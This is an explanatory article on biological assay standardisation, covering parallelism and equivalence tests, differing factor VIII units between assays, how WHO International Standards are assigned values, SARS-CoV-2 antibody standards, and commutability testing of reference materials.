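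A computer will still fit parallel lines to such data and return a potency. If a laboratory tests both preparations at doses of 1, 10 and 100, the best-fitting parallel lines have a slope of 22.5 and give a potency of 2.27. If it uses doses of 10, 100 and 1,000 instead, and the dose-response lines stay straight up to 1,000, the same calculation gives 3.78. The potency on the label would then depend on which doses the laboratory chose.

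A different slope is evidence that the sample is not a diluted or concentrated version of the standard. The sample may contain an active impurity or a breakdown product. The standard can also cause the difference, and USP warns that the sugar groups attached to its molecules can change over time and destroy its similarity to the sample.

### Significance tests and equivalence tests

Measured slopes always differ a little, so a laboratory has to decide how much difference to accept. The traditional method is a significance test, which assumes the slopes are equal and rejects the sample only if the observed difference would be improbable under that assumption. PMDA points out that a sample therefore passes more easily when its data are more scattered.

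Suppose a sample passes the parallelism test if the confidence interval for the ratio of its slope to the standard's includes 1. A careful laboratory measures a ratio of 1.05, with an interval from 1.02 to 1.08, so the sample fails, although a 5% difference in slope may not matter. A careless laboratory measures a ratio of 1.25, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.95, so the sample passes, although its slope could be nearly twice the standard's.

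*A New Model to Calibrate a Reference Standard for Bovine Tuberculin* reports guinea pig trials that compared pairs of batches of bovine tuberculin, a protein extract used in skin tests for tuberculosis in cattle. The third trial found a significant difference in slope between batches RS and BIS, but not between A and RS or between A and BIS. Two lines that are both parallel to a third must be parallel to each other, so either the difference between RS and BIS was a false alarm or at least one of the pairs accepted as parallel differed by an amount the trial could not detect. The accepted results were imprecise enough to make an undetected difference plausible. In the first trial, for example, the potency of RS relative to BIS was 1.23, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 2.03.

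An equivalence test requires the laboratory to show that the slopes are similar enough. The laboratory decides in advance which slope ratios it can tolerate, say 0.80 to 1.25, and accepts the sample only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the ratio lies within those bounds. Under this test, the careful laboratory's sample passes and the careless one's fails. A sample whose true slope ratio is outside the bounds has at most a 5% chance of passing, which USP calls the consumer's risk. The significance test instead controls what USP calls the producer's risk, the chance of losing a good batch. Extra measurements also help a good sample pass an equivalence test, whereas in a significance test they can make it fail over a trivial difference.

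The developers of a laboratory test for pertactin, a component of whooping cough vaccines, changed methods for this reason. *Development of an In Vitro Test Method to Replace an Animal-Based Potency* reports that they began with a significance test and also required the slope ratio to lie between 0.8 and 1.25. For the formal validation they used equivalence testing, with provisional bounds of 0.67 to 1.50 for the slope ratio and 0.50 to 2.00 for the ratio of the upper plateaus. The slope bounds were wider than before, but the whole confidence interval now had to fit inside them.

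An equivalence test depends on its bounds, which are hard to justify. *The First WHO International Standard for Adalimumab* describes a study of the standard for this antibody drug, which treats arthritis and other inflammatory diseases. The organisers sent participants the same material under two codes and set each bound so that 95% of the differences between these identical samples fell within it. This allowed slope ratios of up to 1.38. The method is fair to manufacturers because about 95% of comparisons of identical material pass on each parameter. But USP objects that such bounds reflect only the assay's noise, so a poor assay gets wide bounds and may accept almost any sample. The adalimumab researchers set their bounds to compare laboratories consistently, and they warn against using them in routine work.

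Even a conventional bound on the slope ratio can allow large errors. *Establishment of the first International Standard for human anti-typhoid capsular Vi polysaccharide* accepted ratios from 0.80 to 1.25 and reported no potency when the ratio fell outside that range. The crossing lines in the example above have a slope ratio of 25/20, or 1.25, which is exactly at the upper limit. For straight lines with this ratio, the apparent potency rises by 58% for every tenfold increase in the dose of the standard. Over a twofold range of doses it rises by only 15%, so the error that the bound allows depends on the range of doses in the assay.

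It is better to set the bounds by starting from the error in potency that patients could tolerate and working back to the differences in slope that would cause it. A proposed revision of USP's *Design and Development of Biological Assays* recommends this approach more strongly than the existing text, and updates to this chapter and the one on analysis are expected in the 2025–2030 cycle (Bioprocess Online, 2025). The existing chapter also offers the option of running deliberately degraded samples through the assay and setting the bounds so that these samples fail. Both approaches require evidence from outside the assay, which a laboratory with a new product may not have.

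### What happens when a sample fails

Under the USP procedure, a laboratory checks parallelism before calculating potency. If the sample passes, the laboratory refits the data with curves constrained to be parallel and calculates the potency from that fit. If the sample fails, the laboratory reports "Fails Sample Suitability" instead of a number. Results for other samples in the run remain valid unless the standard behaved abnormally, in which case the whole run is void.

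When parallelism fails, USP considers it inappropriate even to calculate a ratio of EC50s from two separately fitted curves. To choose a better dilution for a repeat test, the laboratory can instead compare the standard's EC50 with the dose of sample that gives the same response. A sample that was too strong or too weak for the straight part of the curve may then pass. Repeating tests selectively, however, can bias the average of the results that are kept. If the slopes differ by the same amount in run after run, the likely cause is a real difference between the preparations or something else in the sample that affects the assay.

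Passing a parallelism test doesn't prove that the two preparations are alike. Different compounds often produce curves of the same shape, and USP allows a relative potency only when the standard and the sample contain the same active substance or mixture of substances. That they do "remains, unavoidably, an assumption" that the assay can refute but not confirm. A modified molecule that is 72% as effective as the natural one at every dose gives a perfectly parallel line and a potency of 0.72 per molecule. In a different assay, the same molecule might be fully effective and have a potency of 1.

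### Factor VIII and two sizes of unit

This happens with factor VIII, a protein that blood needs for clotting. People with haemophilia A have too little of it and inject a replacement, which manufacturers label in IU. *Plasma Clearance of Coagulation Factor VIII and Extension of Its Half-Life*, a review, describes the two kinds of assay in use. In the one-stage assay, a laboratory adds the sample to plasma that lacks factor VIII and times how long a clot takes to form. The chromogenic assay covers only the step that depends on factor VIII, in which activated factor VIII helps produce another clotting factor, Xa. Xa then releases a measurable product from an added chemical. In both assays the laboratory compares the sample with a factor VIII standard and reports IU, but the results can differ for modified versions of the protein. The review attributes most of these differences to bias between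 the assays, so repeating the measurement does not remove them.

Moroctocog alfa, a shortened form of factor VIII made by genetically engineered hamster cells, is sold as ReFacto AF in Europe and as Xyntha elsewhere. According to the European Medicines Agency, the manufacturer calibrates its own potency standards for both products to a WHO International Standard, but uses the chromogenic assay for ReFacto AF and the one-stage assay for Xyntha. As a result, 1 IU of Xyntha is approximately equal to 1.38 IU of ReFacto AF. The same amount of protein is labeled with a different number of units for each product, even though both labels are metrologically traceable to the activity of a WHO standard.

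*Product Approval Information*, from the American review of Xyntha, reports that the manufacturer switched from an in-house standard calibrated with the chromogenic assay to one calibrated with the one-stage assay, without major changes to the process for making the final product. The manufacturer still planned to test each batch with the chromogenic assay. This is legitimate because a batch and an in-house standard of the same protein should give the same ratio in either assay. The two units diverge a step earlier, when the manufacturer compares its shortened protein with the WHO standard. Pfizer says it chose the one-stage assay to align Xyntha with the one-stage tests that clinics use to monitor patients.

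The difference is large enough to affect treatment. emc's *ReFacto AF 1000 IU powder and solvent for solution for injection*, the British product information, gives the dose as body weight × desired rise in factor VIII × 0.5. A 70 kg patient who needs a rise of 100 IU per decilitre before major surgery would therefore need 3,500 IU. A patient who switches from 3,500 IU of Xyntha to 3,500 IU of ReFacto AF gets about 28% less of the protein, and would need about 4,830 IU to get the same amount. A patient who switches in the other direction at the same number of units gets 38% more. emc suggests that doctors consider adjusting the dose of patients who switch from Xyntha, based on the measured rise in factor VIII, and advises patients to take an adequate supply of their product when they travel.

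The same problem arises in monitoring, where one-stage results for patients on ReFacto AF are typically 20–50% lower than chromogenic ones. A doctor who sees a level much lower than expected may suspect that the patient has developed antibodies against the medicine, and *Extended Half-Life Coagulation Factors* warns that misleading results can lead to unnecessary searches for them.

Overestimates may be more dangerous, because they make a patient look protected. The potency of Altuviiio, a longer-acting factor VIII, is stated in one-stage units. FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* warns that the chromogenic assay overestimates it about 2.5-fold, as does the one-stage assay with one particular reagent. A patient with 40 IU per decilitre would appear to have 100, enough for major surgery according to the ReFacto AF guidance. FDA tells laboratories that use these methods to divide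 the result by 2.5.

No single factor can convert results from one assay to the other, because the ratio between them depends on the molecule. *Characteristics of BAY 2599023 in the Current Treatment Landscape of Hemophilia A* reports that one-stage results are usually higher after gene therapy, in which patients make factor VIII from an inserted gene. The ratio may vary even for a single product. *Assessing the Performance of Extended Half-Life Coagulation Factor VIII, FC Fusion Protein* reports results for 56 blood samples from 14 patients on the drug Elocta. The mean was 0.14 IU per millilitre by the chromogenic assay and 0.08 by the one-stage assay. The one-stage result was at most 0.6 times the chromogenic result in 20 samples and identical to it in 16. Some of this variation may be measurement error at low levels, but a doctor could not safely apply one correction factor to every patient.

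IU values can be compared as ratios only between preparations that behave alike. Two vials of ReFacto AF labelled 2,000 and 1,000 IU differ by a factor of two in either assay, because both contain the same protein. A vial of ReFacto AF and a vial of Altuviiio with equal labels have equal activity only when each is measured in the assay its manufacturer chose.

For patients on ReFacto AF, emc recommends the chromogenic assay. Laboratories that use the one-stage assay can correct their results with the ReFacto AF laboratory standard. If the standard and the patient's blood contain the same protein, the assay's bias affects both and cancels, as the sensitivity of the cells did. The correction works less well for a patient who has just switched products, because the blood then contains two proteins and no single product's standard matches the mixture.

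## How a reference standard is given its value

To label a batch, a manufacturer multiplies the batch's relative potency by the number of units in the standard. No laboratory can find the number of units by measuring the standard alone. For an International Standard, WHO assigns it after a process that usually takes several years and involves laboratories in many countries.

WHO (2026) published the current rules for this process on 29 May. They replace its 2004 *Recommendations for the preparation, characterization and establishment of international and other biological reference standards*. WHO began the revision in 2024 after users raised questions about terminology, emergencies, commutability, stability testing and the assignment of units, according to its report on a September 2025 consultation. The draft discussed there referred to "international biological reference preparations".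 The published title refers to "WHO international biological reference standards" and covers their use as well as their preparation and establishment.

WHO's *Providing International biological reference standards* summarises the process, describes a streamlined route for standards needed urgently in a pandemic, and mentions standards to which WHO assigns no unit. Commutability was already a requirement before the revision. A reference material is commutable if the results of different methods are related in the same way for the material as for real samples. In a draft manual on antibody standards, WHO (2021) told laboratories to establish commutability by experiment for every International Standard, using patients' samples.

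### Material, filling and stability

A project starts with a request to WHO's Expert Committee on Biological Standardization. The committee is made up of scientists from national regulators, universities, research institutes and public health bodies, and reports directly to WHO's Executive Board, according to WHO's *Expert Committee on Biological Standardization*. WHO's *ECBS 2025* lists the papers for the committee's October 2025 meeting, which include requests to start new projects and study reports on finished ones.

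The organisers then look for a candidate material that resembles what laboratories will measure as closely as feasible. For tests that detect a virus by its genes, for example, WHO's draft manual calls for virus from patients, in plasma, the liquid part of the blood. A synthetic copy of the gene would be easier to make in quantity, and WHO accepts such copies in a secondary standard for one test. But an International Standard has to serve many tests, including those that must first break open the virus.

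Next, a laboratory divides the material among hundreds or thousands of ampoules and usually freeze-dries them. The filling has to be precise because the IU is a fraction of an ampoule's contents, and no two ampoules hold exactly the same amount. WHO's draft manual assigns no uncertainty to the primary standard because its value is exact by definition. However, *WHO International Standards for antibodies to HPV6 HPV11 HPV31 HPV33 HPV45 HPV52* derives an uncertainty from the variation in fill weights. The paper describes standards for antibodies against seven types of human papillomavirus (HPV), a cause of cervical cancer. If fill weights vary by 0.5%, the amounts in two ampoules opened in different laboratories typically differ by 0.5% × √2, or about 0.7%, which few bioassays could detect.

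Stability is harder to test, because nothing ranks above the standard to which a laboratory could compare it. Instead, the laboratory keeps some ampoules in the best storage conditions it has, which WHO's draft manual calls the baseline, and others at higher temperatures, and then compares them. It can extrapolate from the warm ampoules with the Arrhenius equation,

*k* = *A* e^(−*E*/*RT*)

where *k* is the rate of loss, *T* the absolute temperature, *R* the gas constant, and *A* and *E* are constants of the reaction. Suppose that ampoules lose 10% of their activity in a year at 37 °C and 2% at 20 °C. These figures give *E*/*R* a value of about 8,800 kelvin, and the predicted loss at −20 °C is then about 0.02% a year. The prediction assumes that the same reaction causes the loss at every temperature, so custodians go on testing ampoules while the standard is in use.

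### The collaborative study

The organisers then send the candidate to other laboratories. *Application of IUPAC-IFCC recommendations on quantities and units* (Dybkaer and Storring, 1994) describes a procedure, taken from earlier WHO guidelines, that begins with a pilot study. The main study usually has 15 to 30 participants, who use different methods. *Immunological Assays used to Support Efficacy of Zika Virus Vaccines* reports that 19 laboratories from six countries took part in the 2016 study of Zika virus antibodies. They used both neutralisation tests, which measure how well antibodies block infection, and enzyme immunoassays.

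Each laboratory tests the candidate by its own method, together with other samples and any earlier standard. It can then express every sample relative to the candidate. In the example below, four laboratories measure the same patient's serum, and each reports a titre, the highest dilution at which the serum still blocks the virus. The organisers provisionally assign the candidate a value of 1,000 IU per millilitre.

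| Laboratory | Titre of candidate | Titre of patient's serum | Ratio | Patient's serum in IU/ml |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 500 |
| B | 800 | 480 | 0.60 | 600 |
| C | 1,600 | 720 | 0.45 | 450 |
| D | 400 | 220 | 0.55 | 550 |

The serum's titres differ by a factor of seven, but the results in IU differ only by a factor of 1.3. Laboratory C's test is eight times as sensitive as laboratory A's, and taking the ratio to the standard removes most of that difference.

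Statisticians work with the logarithms of such results, so that an estimate twice what it should be balances one that is half what it should be. They usually state the spread as a geometric coefficient of variation (GCV), which equals 10^*s* − 1, where *s* is the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithms. In the example, expressing the results against the candidate reduces the GCV from 140% to 13%, and the combined result for the serum is about 520 IU per millilitre. A candidate that left the GCV at 140% would be of no use, even if it were perfectly stable. Dybkaer and Storring list the capacity to reduce variation between laboratories among the properties that organisers must examine in a first standard.

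The candidate still needs its own number, which is arbitrary when the substance has no earlier unit. The HPV researchers assigned 2 IU to the ampoule for type 45 antibodies and 20 IU to the one for type 58 antibodies, values of about the same order of magnitude as those of two older HPV standards. IU for different HPV types are not comparable because each refers to a different stored sample, so the second ampoule does not necessarily contain ten times as much antibody as the first. A replacement's number is not arbitrary, because it has to continue the existing unit, as the TSH replacement's did.

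### Decision, custody and distribution

The organisers submit their report to WHO, and the Expert Committee considers it in stages. At the October 2025 meeting, representatives of outside organisations joined an open session on the first day, and regulators and government experts took part in the main discussion. The committee made its decisions on the last day in a closed session attended only by its members and the WHO secretariat, according to WHO's *Main outcomes of the 81st meeting* (2025). It recommended 17 standards, six replacements and eleven new ones, as GaBI Online's *WHO to remove animal tests and establish 17 reference standards for biologicals* also reports.

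Custodian laboratories, usually WHO collaborating centres such as NIBSC, then store the ampoules and distribute them to national control laboratories, manufacturers and other qualified laboratories. Stocks can be small. In October 2022 NIBSC had about 600 ampoules of the standard for HPV type 31 antibodies and about 3,000 for type 33.

National authorities make secondary standards, which they may calibrate in the study that establishes the International Standard, in a smaller regional study, or in a few laboratories using a few methods. A value set in a few laboratories is reliable only for the methods they used. WHO's draft manual therefore gives a secondary standard a measurement uncertainty that is specific to the assay.

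### Standards without a unit

WHO assigns a value only where appropriate. An IU measures how much of an activity a sample contains, but some reference materials have another purpose. In April 2026 the committee established reagents for whole-genome sequencing of the virus in oral polio vaccine (NIBSC, *New standards established at WHO Expert Committee on Biological Standardisation April meeting*, 2026). A control laboratory sequences a vaccine to look for mutations, and it needs a sample with known mutations to check that its method finds them. The useful value for that sample is the proportion of the virus that carries each mutation, and an IU would add nothing.

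At the same meeting the committee established a heparin standard for calibrating molecular weight. Manufacturers use IU to state how strongly heparin inhibits clotting, but a laboratory that measures the lengths of the sugar chains needs a sample with a known distribution of molecular weights.

Sometimes a unit can't be justified. Different patients' antibodies against the same drug may bind to different parts of it, and their dose-response lines may not be parallel. A single potency would then be meaningless, for the reasons given for crossing lines, but a laboratory could still use a sample of these antibodies to check that its test detects weak antibodies.

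### Many methods or one

When a study is meant to continue an old unit or to state a mass, there is a correct answer that a method can miss. WHO includes every valid method and averages the results. Bristow defends this by dividing a laboratory's error into imprecision, the scatter that repeated tests would show, and bias, the consistent error of the method. Averaging over many methods can cancel the bias, so the result is accurate but imprecise. He objected to using a single reference method for TSH because the result would be precise but inaccurate.

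The arithmetic supports his argument if the methods err independently. Suppose each method has a bias of around 20%, as likely to be upward as downward. The average of sixteen methods then has a typical bias of 20%/√16, or 5%. If sixteen laboratories all use the same method, their average is still off by around 20%, even if their results agree to within 1%.

The methods used in a study are not a random sample, so the mean result depends on which laboratories take part, even if none of them makes a mistake. Suppose 20 laboratories use immunoassays and find 5.0 IU in the candidate, while five use bioassays and find 3.0 IU. The mean of all the results is 4.6 IU, but it would have been 4.0 IU if five laboratories had used each method. If the immunoassays detect damaged molecules that the bioassays do not, the two methods measure different quantities, and 4.6 IU is a weighted average of the two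 rather than a better estimate of either.

Clinical chemists generally prefer to agree on one reference method. Bristow gives the example of the hormone cortisol. Chemists assign a value to a urine sample with added cortisol using gas chromatography and mass spectrometry, which separate the substances in the sample and identify them by mass. Hospital immunoassays are then calibrated with that sample. This works because cortisol is a single small molecule, so it is clear what the reference method should measure. Bristow estimates that results trace to SI units for about 100 of the substances measured in diagnosis, including glucose and cholesterol, but not for about 500 others.

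Dybkaer and Storring wrote their recommendations for a joint working group of IUPAC and IFCC, the international bodies for chemistry and clinical chemistry. Three of the group's seven members came from WHO, and Storring worked at NIBSC, the same laboratory as Bristow. The group nevertheless treated the IU as a workaround for not knowing which molecule to count, and it recommended the mole, the SI unit for amount of substance, whenever the molecule is known. It noted that clinical laboratories seldom use biological tests, so a unit based on one may not be relevant to the immunoassays they do use. It also held that when the size of an IU depends on the procedure, all the laboratories in a study may need to use the same procedure.

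The group did see value in combining methods, though in different circumstances from Bristow. It found "metrological strength" in using different methods, and even different principles of measurement, when a study assigns an SI value to a known molecule. The distinction makes sense because, when several methods measure the same molecule, their agreement is evidence that the value is right, and a disagreement shows that at least one has an error. Methods that respond to different features of a variable mixture have no common target, so their average need not match anything in the sample.

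Bristow's best answer is that many substances have no reference method to choose. He sets six requirements for such a method, including that it be stable between laboratories and over time, and that it describe the substance completely as a single chemical entity. By his count, the chromatographic method for growth hormone meets four, and no method for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) meets any. If a committee picked one of the TSH immunoassays anyway, laboratories with other tests would take on its bias, and the unit would depend on a technique that may become obsolete. When manufacturers chose their own methods for factor VIII, the result was units of two different sizes.

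By June 2004 the argument had commercial consequences, because European regulations required manufacturers of diagnostic tests to use "higher order" standards. WHO held a consultation in Geneva on how to apply traceability and uncertainty to biological standards, partly to ensure that its own standards would qualify.

Whether to average the methods or rely on a single one depends on the data. If the differences between methods look random, an average is reasonable and a single method is needlessly risky. If the methods fall into groups that disagree consistently, an average hides the disagreement, and it is better to assign each group its own value. Dybkaer and Storring proposed a notation that would show how a result was obtained. A concentration of luteinising hormone, which triggers ovulation, would be reported as an "arbitrary substance concentration" followed by the test procedure and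 the code of the standard. That is clumsy on a hospital report, but a doctor could see at once whether two results came from the same kind of test.

### Growth hormone and the change to milligrams

WHO has used both approaches for growth hormone. It assigned the first standard, 80/505, a value of 4.4 IU per ampoule by averaging the results of bioassays, immunoassays and receptor assays, which measure binding to the protein the hormone uses to act on cells. Bristow plots the individual estimates on a logarithmic scale from 0.6 to 10 IU per ampoule, which suggests that they varied widely.

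The sixteen laboratories that measured the second standard by a single chromatographic method agreed much more closely, with a relative standard deviation of 2.69% around their mean of 1.933 mg. If the laboratories' errors were independent, the standard error of the mean is 2.69%/√16, or about 0.7% (0.013 mg). This figure reflects only the differences among laboratories, so it leaves out any error that the method makes in all sixteen.

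The change required a purer material as well as better chromatography. The pituitary gland releases growth hormone in several forms, called isoforms, and the early standards were pituitary extracts containing a mixture of them. The review *Growth hormone* explains that nobody knew exactly how much hormone was in an ampoule. Genetically engineered cells later produced only the main isoform, which has a molecular weight of about 22,000, so chemists could say which molecule they were weighing. As with insulin, the measurand changed, here from the combined activity of a mixture, which the 4.4 IU described, to the mass of one isoform.

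Clinical laboratories wanted to switch from units to mass for growth hormone because the number of units in a milligram changed from one standard to the next. WHO's conventional values put 2.0 units in a milligram of the pituitary preparation 66/217, 2.6 in a milligram of 80/505 and 3.0 in a milligram of the engineered hormone. A threshold of 20 milliunits per litre therefore converts to 10 µg per litre with the first factor, 7.7 with the second and 6.7 with the third. Recent guidelines no longer support conventional units for growth hormone.

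The milligram value leaves out activity, which is why Bristow also requires a bioassay. It also leaves out the other isoforms, which are still present in a patient's blood. Suppose a blood sample contains 8 µg per litre of the main isoform and 2 µg per litre of others. A laboratory whose immunoassay recognises only the main isoform reports 8 µg per litre, and one whose immunoassay recognises all of them equally reports 10. Both laboratories have calibrated their tests correctly against the same standard in milligrams. Their results differ because the SI unit defines the scale but doesn't specify which molecules to count.

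### The first SARS-CoV-2 antibody standard

In 2020 vaccine developers needed a common unit for antibodies against SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Early trials of three vaccines all showed an immune response, but the laboratories had used different tests and reported results in their own units. As *WHO International Standard for evaluation of the antibody response to COVID-19 vaccines* argued, nobody could tell which vaccine produced the strongest response. The article also explains that a mass of antibody could not serve as the unit, because immune serum is a mixture of antibodies that bind to different parts of the virus, and what they share is the effect of blocking infection.

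The organisers made the candidate, coded 20/136, from the pooled plasma of eleven people who had recovered from the infection. Each ampoule contains the freeze-dried equivalent of 0.25 ml of plasma, treated with solvent and detergent to reduce the risk from any virus, according to the NIBSC instructions quoted in *Calibration of two validated SARS-CoV-2 pseudovirus neutralization assays for COVID-19 vaccine evaluation*. Laboratories in an international collaborative study tested the candidate with a range of methods. *Establishment of national standard for anti-SARS-Cov-2 neutralizing antibody in China* reports that expressing their results relative to 20/136 reduced the GCV between laboratories. In December 2020, the committee established 20/136 as the International Standard, with a value of 250 IU per ampoule.

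An ampoule dissolved in 0.25 ml therefore has 1,000 IU per millilitre for neutralisation. The same material also has an arbitrary value of 1,000 binding antibody units (BAU) per millilitre for tests that measure only whether antibodies attach to part of the virus. *Validation and performance of a multiplex serology assay to quantify antibody responses* notes that BAU are meant for comparing tests that detect the same class of antibody against the same target.

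This restriction matters because the standard has the same value, 1,000, for every target. A person with 500 BAU per millilitre against the virus's spike protein and 500 against its nucleocapsid, the protein that packages its genes, has half the standard's concentration of each antibody. The two amounts may still differ, because the pooled plasma used as the standard may contain much more of one antibody than the other. BAU also cannot be converted into IU. *Harmonization of Determination of SARS-CoV-2 Antibodies* reports that calibration to the standard did not always bring commercial binding tests into agreement, even when they had the same target.

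The first vaccine trials began before the standard was ready. WHO's draft manual recommends that laboratories in this position run the same serum, called a working reagent, in every test and keep enough of it to measure against the International Standard later. If the reagent turns out to contain 400 IU per millilitre, a volunteer whose serum was a quarter as strong had 100 IU per millilitre, and nobody has to repeat the trial. In the United States, the Frederick National Laboratory for Cancer Research later calibrated a secondary standard to 20/136, according to *Lack of harmonisation in immunological data*.

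China established a national standard before WHO's existed, and its laboratories later measured the Chinese standard in IU. They used two neutralisation methods, one of which relies on a pseudovirus, a harmless virus that carries the spike protein. The ordinary method gave 330 IU per millilitre (interval 280 to 390), and the pseudovirus method gave 520 (interval 410 to 660). The difference was statistically significant, so the researchers gave the material a separate value for each method.

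A single averaged value would have been about 414 IU. A laboratory using the ordinary method would have reported results 25% too high and one using the pseudovirus method 20% too low, so their results would have differed by a factor of 1.6, as the methods do on this material. With a separate value for each method, both laboratories can get the same result for a patient's serum, provided that the serum responds to the two methods as 20/136 does.

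WHO has since done something similar for Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, a viral disease that people catch mainly from ticks and livestock. In April 2026 the committee established one antibody standard for neutralisation tests and another for binding tests. Their codes, 24/228_NT and 24/228_BA, suggest that both are the same material.

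## Commutability and agreement between clinical assays

The Chinese antibody standard received a separate value for each neutralisation method. The two methods could then agree on a patient's serum only if the serum responded to them as the WHO standard did. A standard that behaves like patients' samples in this way is commutable. Hospitals depend on commutability for most blood tests, because competing manufacturers sell assays for the same substance and doctors judge all the results by the same limits.

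Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025) explain in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification* that, for a standard to be commutable, the same amount of a substance in the standard and in routine samples has to produce the same response in different measuring systems. They stress that a standard can be commutable for one pair of methods but not for another.

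### How a shared standard can create a disagreement

Suppose that assays A and B agree on every patient's sample. Their manufacturers then obtain a freeze-dried standard with an assigned value of 100 units per litre. Assay A measures 100 units per litre in the standard, but assay B measures only 80. The manufacturer of B concludes that its assay reads 20% low and multiplies all its results by 100/80, or 1.25. Both assays now give 100 for the standard, but a patient's sample that gives 40 on assay A gives 50 on assay B. Adjusting assay B to match the standard has created a 25% disagreement on patients' samples.

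Let *p* be the ratio of assay B's result to assay A's on patients' samples, and *s* the same ratio on the standard. After both manufacturers calibrate to the standard, the ratio on patients' samples becomes *p*/*s*.

| Situation | B/A on patients before (*p*) | B/A on the standard (*s*) | B/A on patients after (*p*/*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commutable standard | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Example above | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
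| Imperfect but useful standard | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

In the last row, the standard is not commutable, yet calibration reduces a twofold difference between the assays to 17%. Whether a noncommutable standard worsens agreement depends on how well the assays agreed before calibration.

Assay B might read the standard low because freeze-drying altered the part of the molecule to which the assay's antibody binds, or because the producer took the hormone from a gland, where its form differs from the form in blood. The assay may also react to the matrix, which is everything in the sample other than the hormone, and the matrix may differ between the standard and fresh serum. Diluting the standard and checking for parallelism would not reveal a shortfall that is the same proportion at every dilution.

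The usual calibration check would not reveal it either, since both assays now give exactly the assigned value for the standard. This helps explain how such standards came into use. According to a presentation published by BIPM, a 1998 European directive required traceability to higher-order references without specifying that they had to suit the purpose, and producers never assessed many reference materials for commutability.

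### Testing a standard against patients' samples

In 2018, a working group of IFCC, the international federation for clinical chemistry, published a three-part method for testing commutability. *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 1* (Miller, Schimmel and colleagues) describes the experiment. The organisers collect samples from individual patients, whose concentrations span that of the candidate standard. They measure the samples and the candidate with every assay, then compare the differences between assays.

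The comparison works on pairs of assays. In the approach of Nilsson, Budd and colleagues, in *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 2*, the quantity of interest is a difference in bias. With logarithmic results it is

*d* = ln(*y*/*x*) for the standard − mean of ln(*y*/*x*) for the patients' samples

where *x* and *y* are the results of the two assays. For assays A and B above, the patients' mean is 0 and the standard's value is ln 0.80, so *d* is −0.22. A commutable standard has a *d* near zero, however large the bias between the assays. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with two assays that differ by 18% on average. Calibration can remove that difference, so it does not count against a candidate that shows about the same 18%.

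The organisers set a limit for *d* in advance and accept the candidate only if the whole uncertainty interval around *d* is within it. If the interval lies entirely outside the limit, the candidate is noncommutable, and if it crosses the limit, the result is indeterminate. As in the equivalence test for parallelism, poor data cannot produce a pass. In the same illustration, three of five candidates pass with one pair of assays. With another pair that includes a noisier assay, two of those three become indeterminate under the same limit.

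An older approach, from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), bases the limit on the scatter of patients' results. The laboratory fits a line through the results of the two assays and accepts the standard if it falls within the band expected to contain 95% of patients' samples. As with parallelism bounds based on an assay's own noise, almost any standard will pass if the assays are imprecise. Miller and colleagues recommend against such limits because they vary between pairs of assays and are not based on medical needs.

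Miller, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for Setting a Criterion for Assessing Commutability*, instead base the limit on the largest uncertainty that doctors can tolerate in a patient's result. They allow the standard's noncommutability to account for only a fraction of that uncertainty, because errors in the standard's value, in the manufacturer's own calibrators and in the hospital's measurement also contribute.

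Strict limits require samples from many patients. Suppose the difference between two assays varies from patient to patient with a standard deviation of 8%, because each person's blood contains different interfering substances. Repeating the measurement of one person's sample does not reduce this variation. With 30 patients, the mean difference has a standard error of 8%/√30, or about 1.5%. If the standard's own result has a standard error of 1%, the combined standard error is 1.8%, and an interval of twice that extends 3.6% on either side of *d*. Under a limit of 5%, a candidate passes only if its measured *d* is below 1.4%. With 120 patients, it passes at up to about 2.5%.

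The last of the 2018 papers describes a third approach, which is to recalibrate every assay with the candidate material and check whether patients' results then agree. This directly tests how well the material works in practice, but it suits only materials intended as calibrators, not those that hospitals use to check the accuracy of assays that are already calibrated.

Whether a material is judged commutable can depend on which approach the laboratory chooses. *Comparability of thyroid-stimulating hormone immunoassays using fresh frozen human sera* reports that Chinese quality-control materials for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) were commutable for three of seven assay pairs by the CLSI approach and for five by the IFCC approach. The CLSI limit, which is based on scatter, is therefore not always the more lenient one.

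*Commutability assessment of new standard reference materials (SRMs)* tested three vitamin D materials with both approaches and with a CLSI variant that uses a preset limit. It used samples from 50 donors and an IFCC limit of 8.8%. Recent studies of other substances set limits from 4% to 23.7%. Differences in medical needs between substances justify some of this range, but *Using native human sera to assess the suitability of external quality assessment* reports that researchers have not agreed on how to set the limit, and that the IFCC criterion may require impractically large studies.

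### What a verdict covers

A finding of commutability applies strictly to the assays and reagent batches in the study. Laboratories assume that it also holds for later batches, which Miller and colleagues accept as reasonable unless the manufacturer changes the reagent substantially. For a new assay, Miller, Deprez and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating commutability of an existing certified reference material*, recommend a smaller study in which the manufacturer uses patients' samples to compare the new assay with at least one for which the standard has already been found commutable.

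A replacement batch of the standard also needs testing. Because errors can accumulate over successive batches, as they do with International Standards, *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch of a secondary calibrator* advises against comparing each batch only with its predecessor. Every comparison should include samples of a batch that passed a full assessment, which requires the producer to keep some of that batch.

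Even a commutable standard removes only the differences that are the same for all patients. If a drug in one patient's blood interferes with assay B, that patient's result remains wrong after calibration. JCTLM (2018), the joint committee that lists suitable reference materials and methods for laboratory medicine, considers it equally essential that every assay be selective enough for the substance it is meant to measure.

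### Standards that pass and standards that fail

*Commutability of Possible External Quality Assessment Materials for Cardiac Troponin Measurement* tested materials for troponin I, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Dilutions of a NIST reference material were commutable for two of six assay pairs. For the other pairs, the bias due to the material ranged from −65% to 124%. A manufacturer that calibrated to these dilutions could therefore have more than doubled the disagreement between two assays. Pools of ordinary human serum were commutable for every pair, while material from pigs was commutable for none, and one assay did not react to it.

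A standard can be commutable despite its processing and origin. *Assessment of WHO 07/202 reference material and human serum pools for commutability* examined a WHO standard for a receptor protein that doctors measure to detect iron deficiency. Three methods gave results within about 20% of the standard's stated values, and the others differed by roughly 75% to 230%. The standard still passed the IFCC tests because the methods differed in much the same way on patients' samples.

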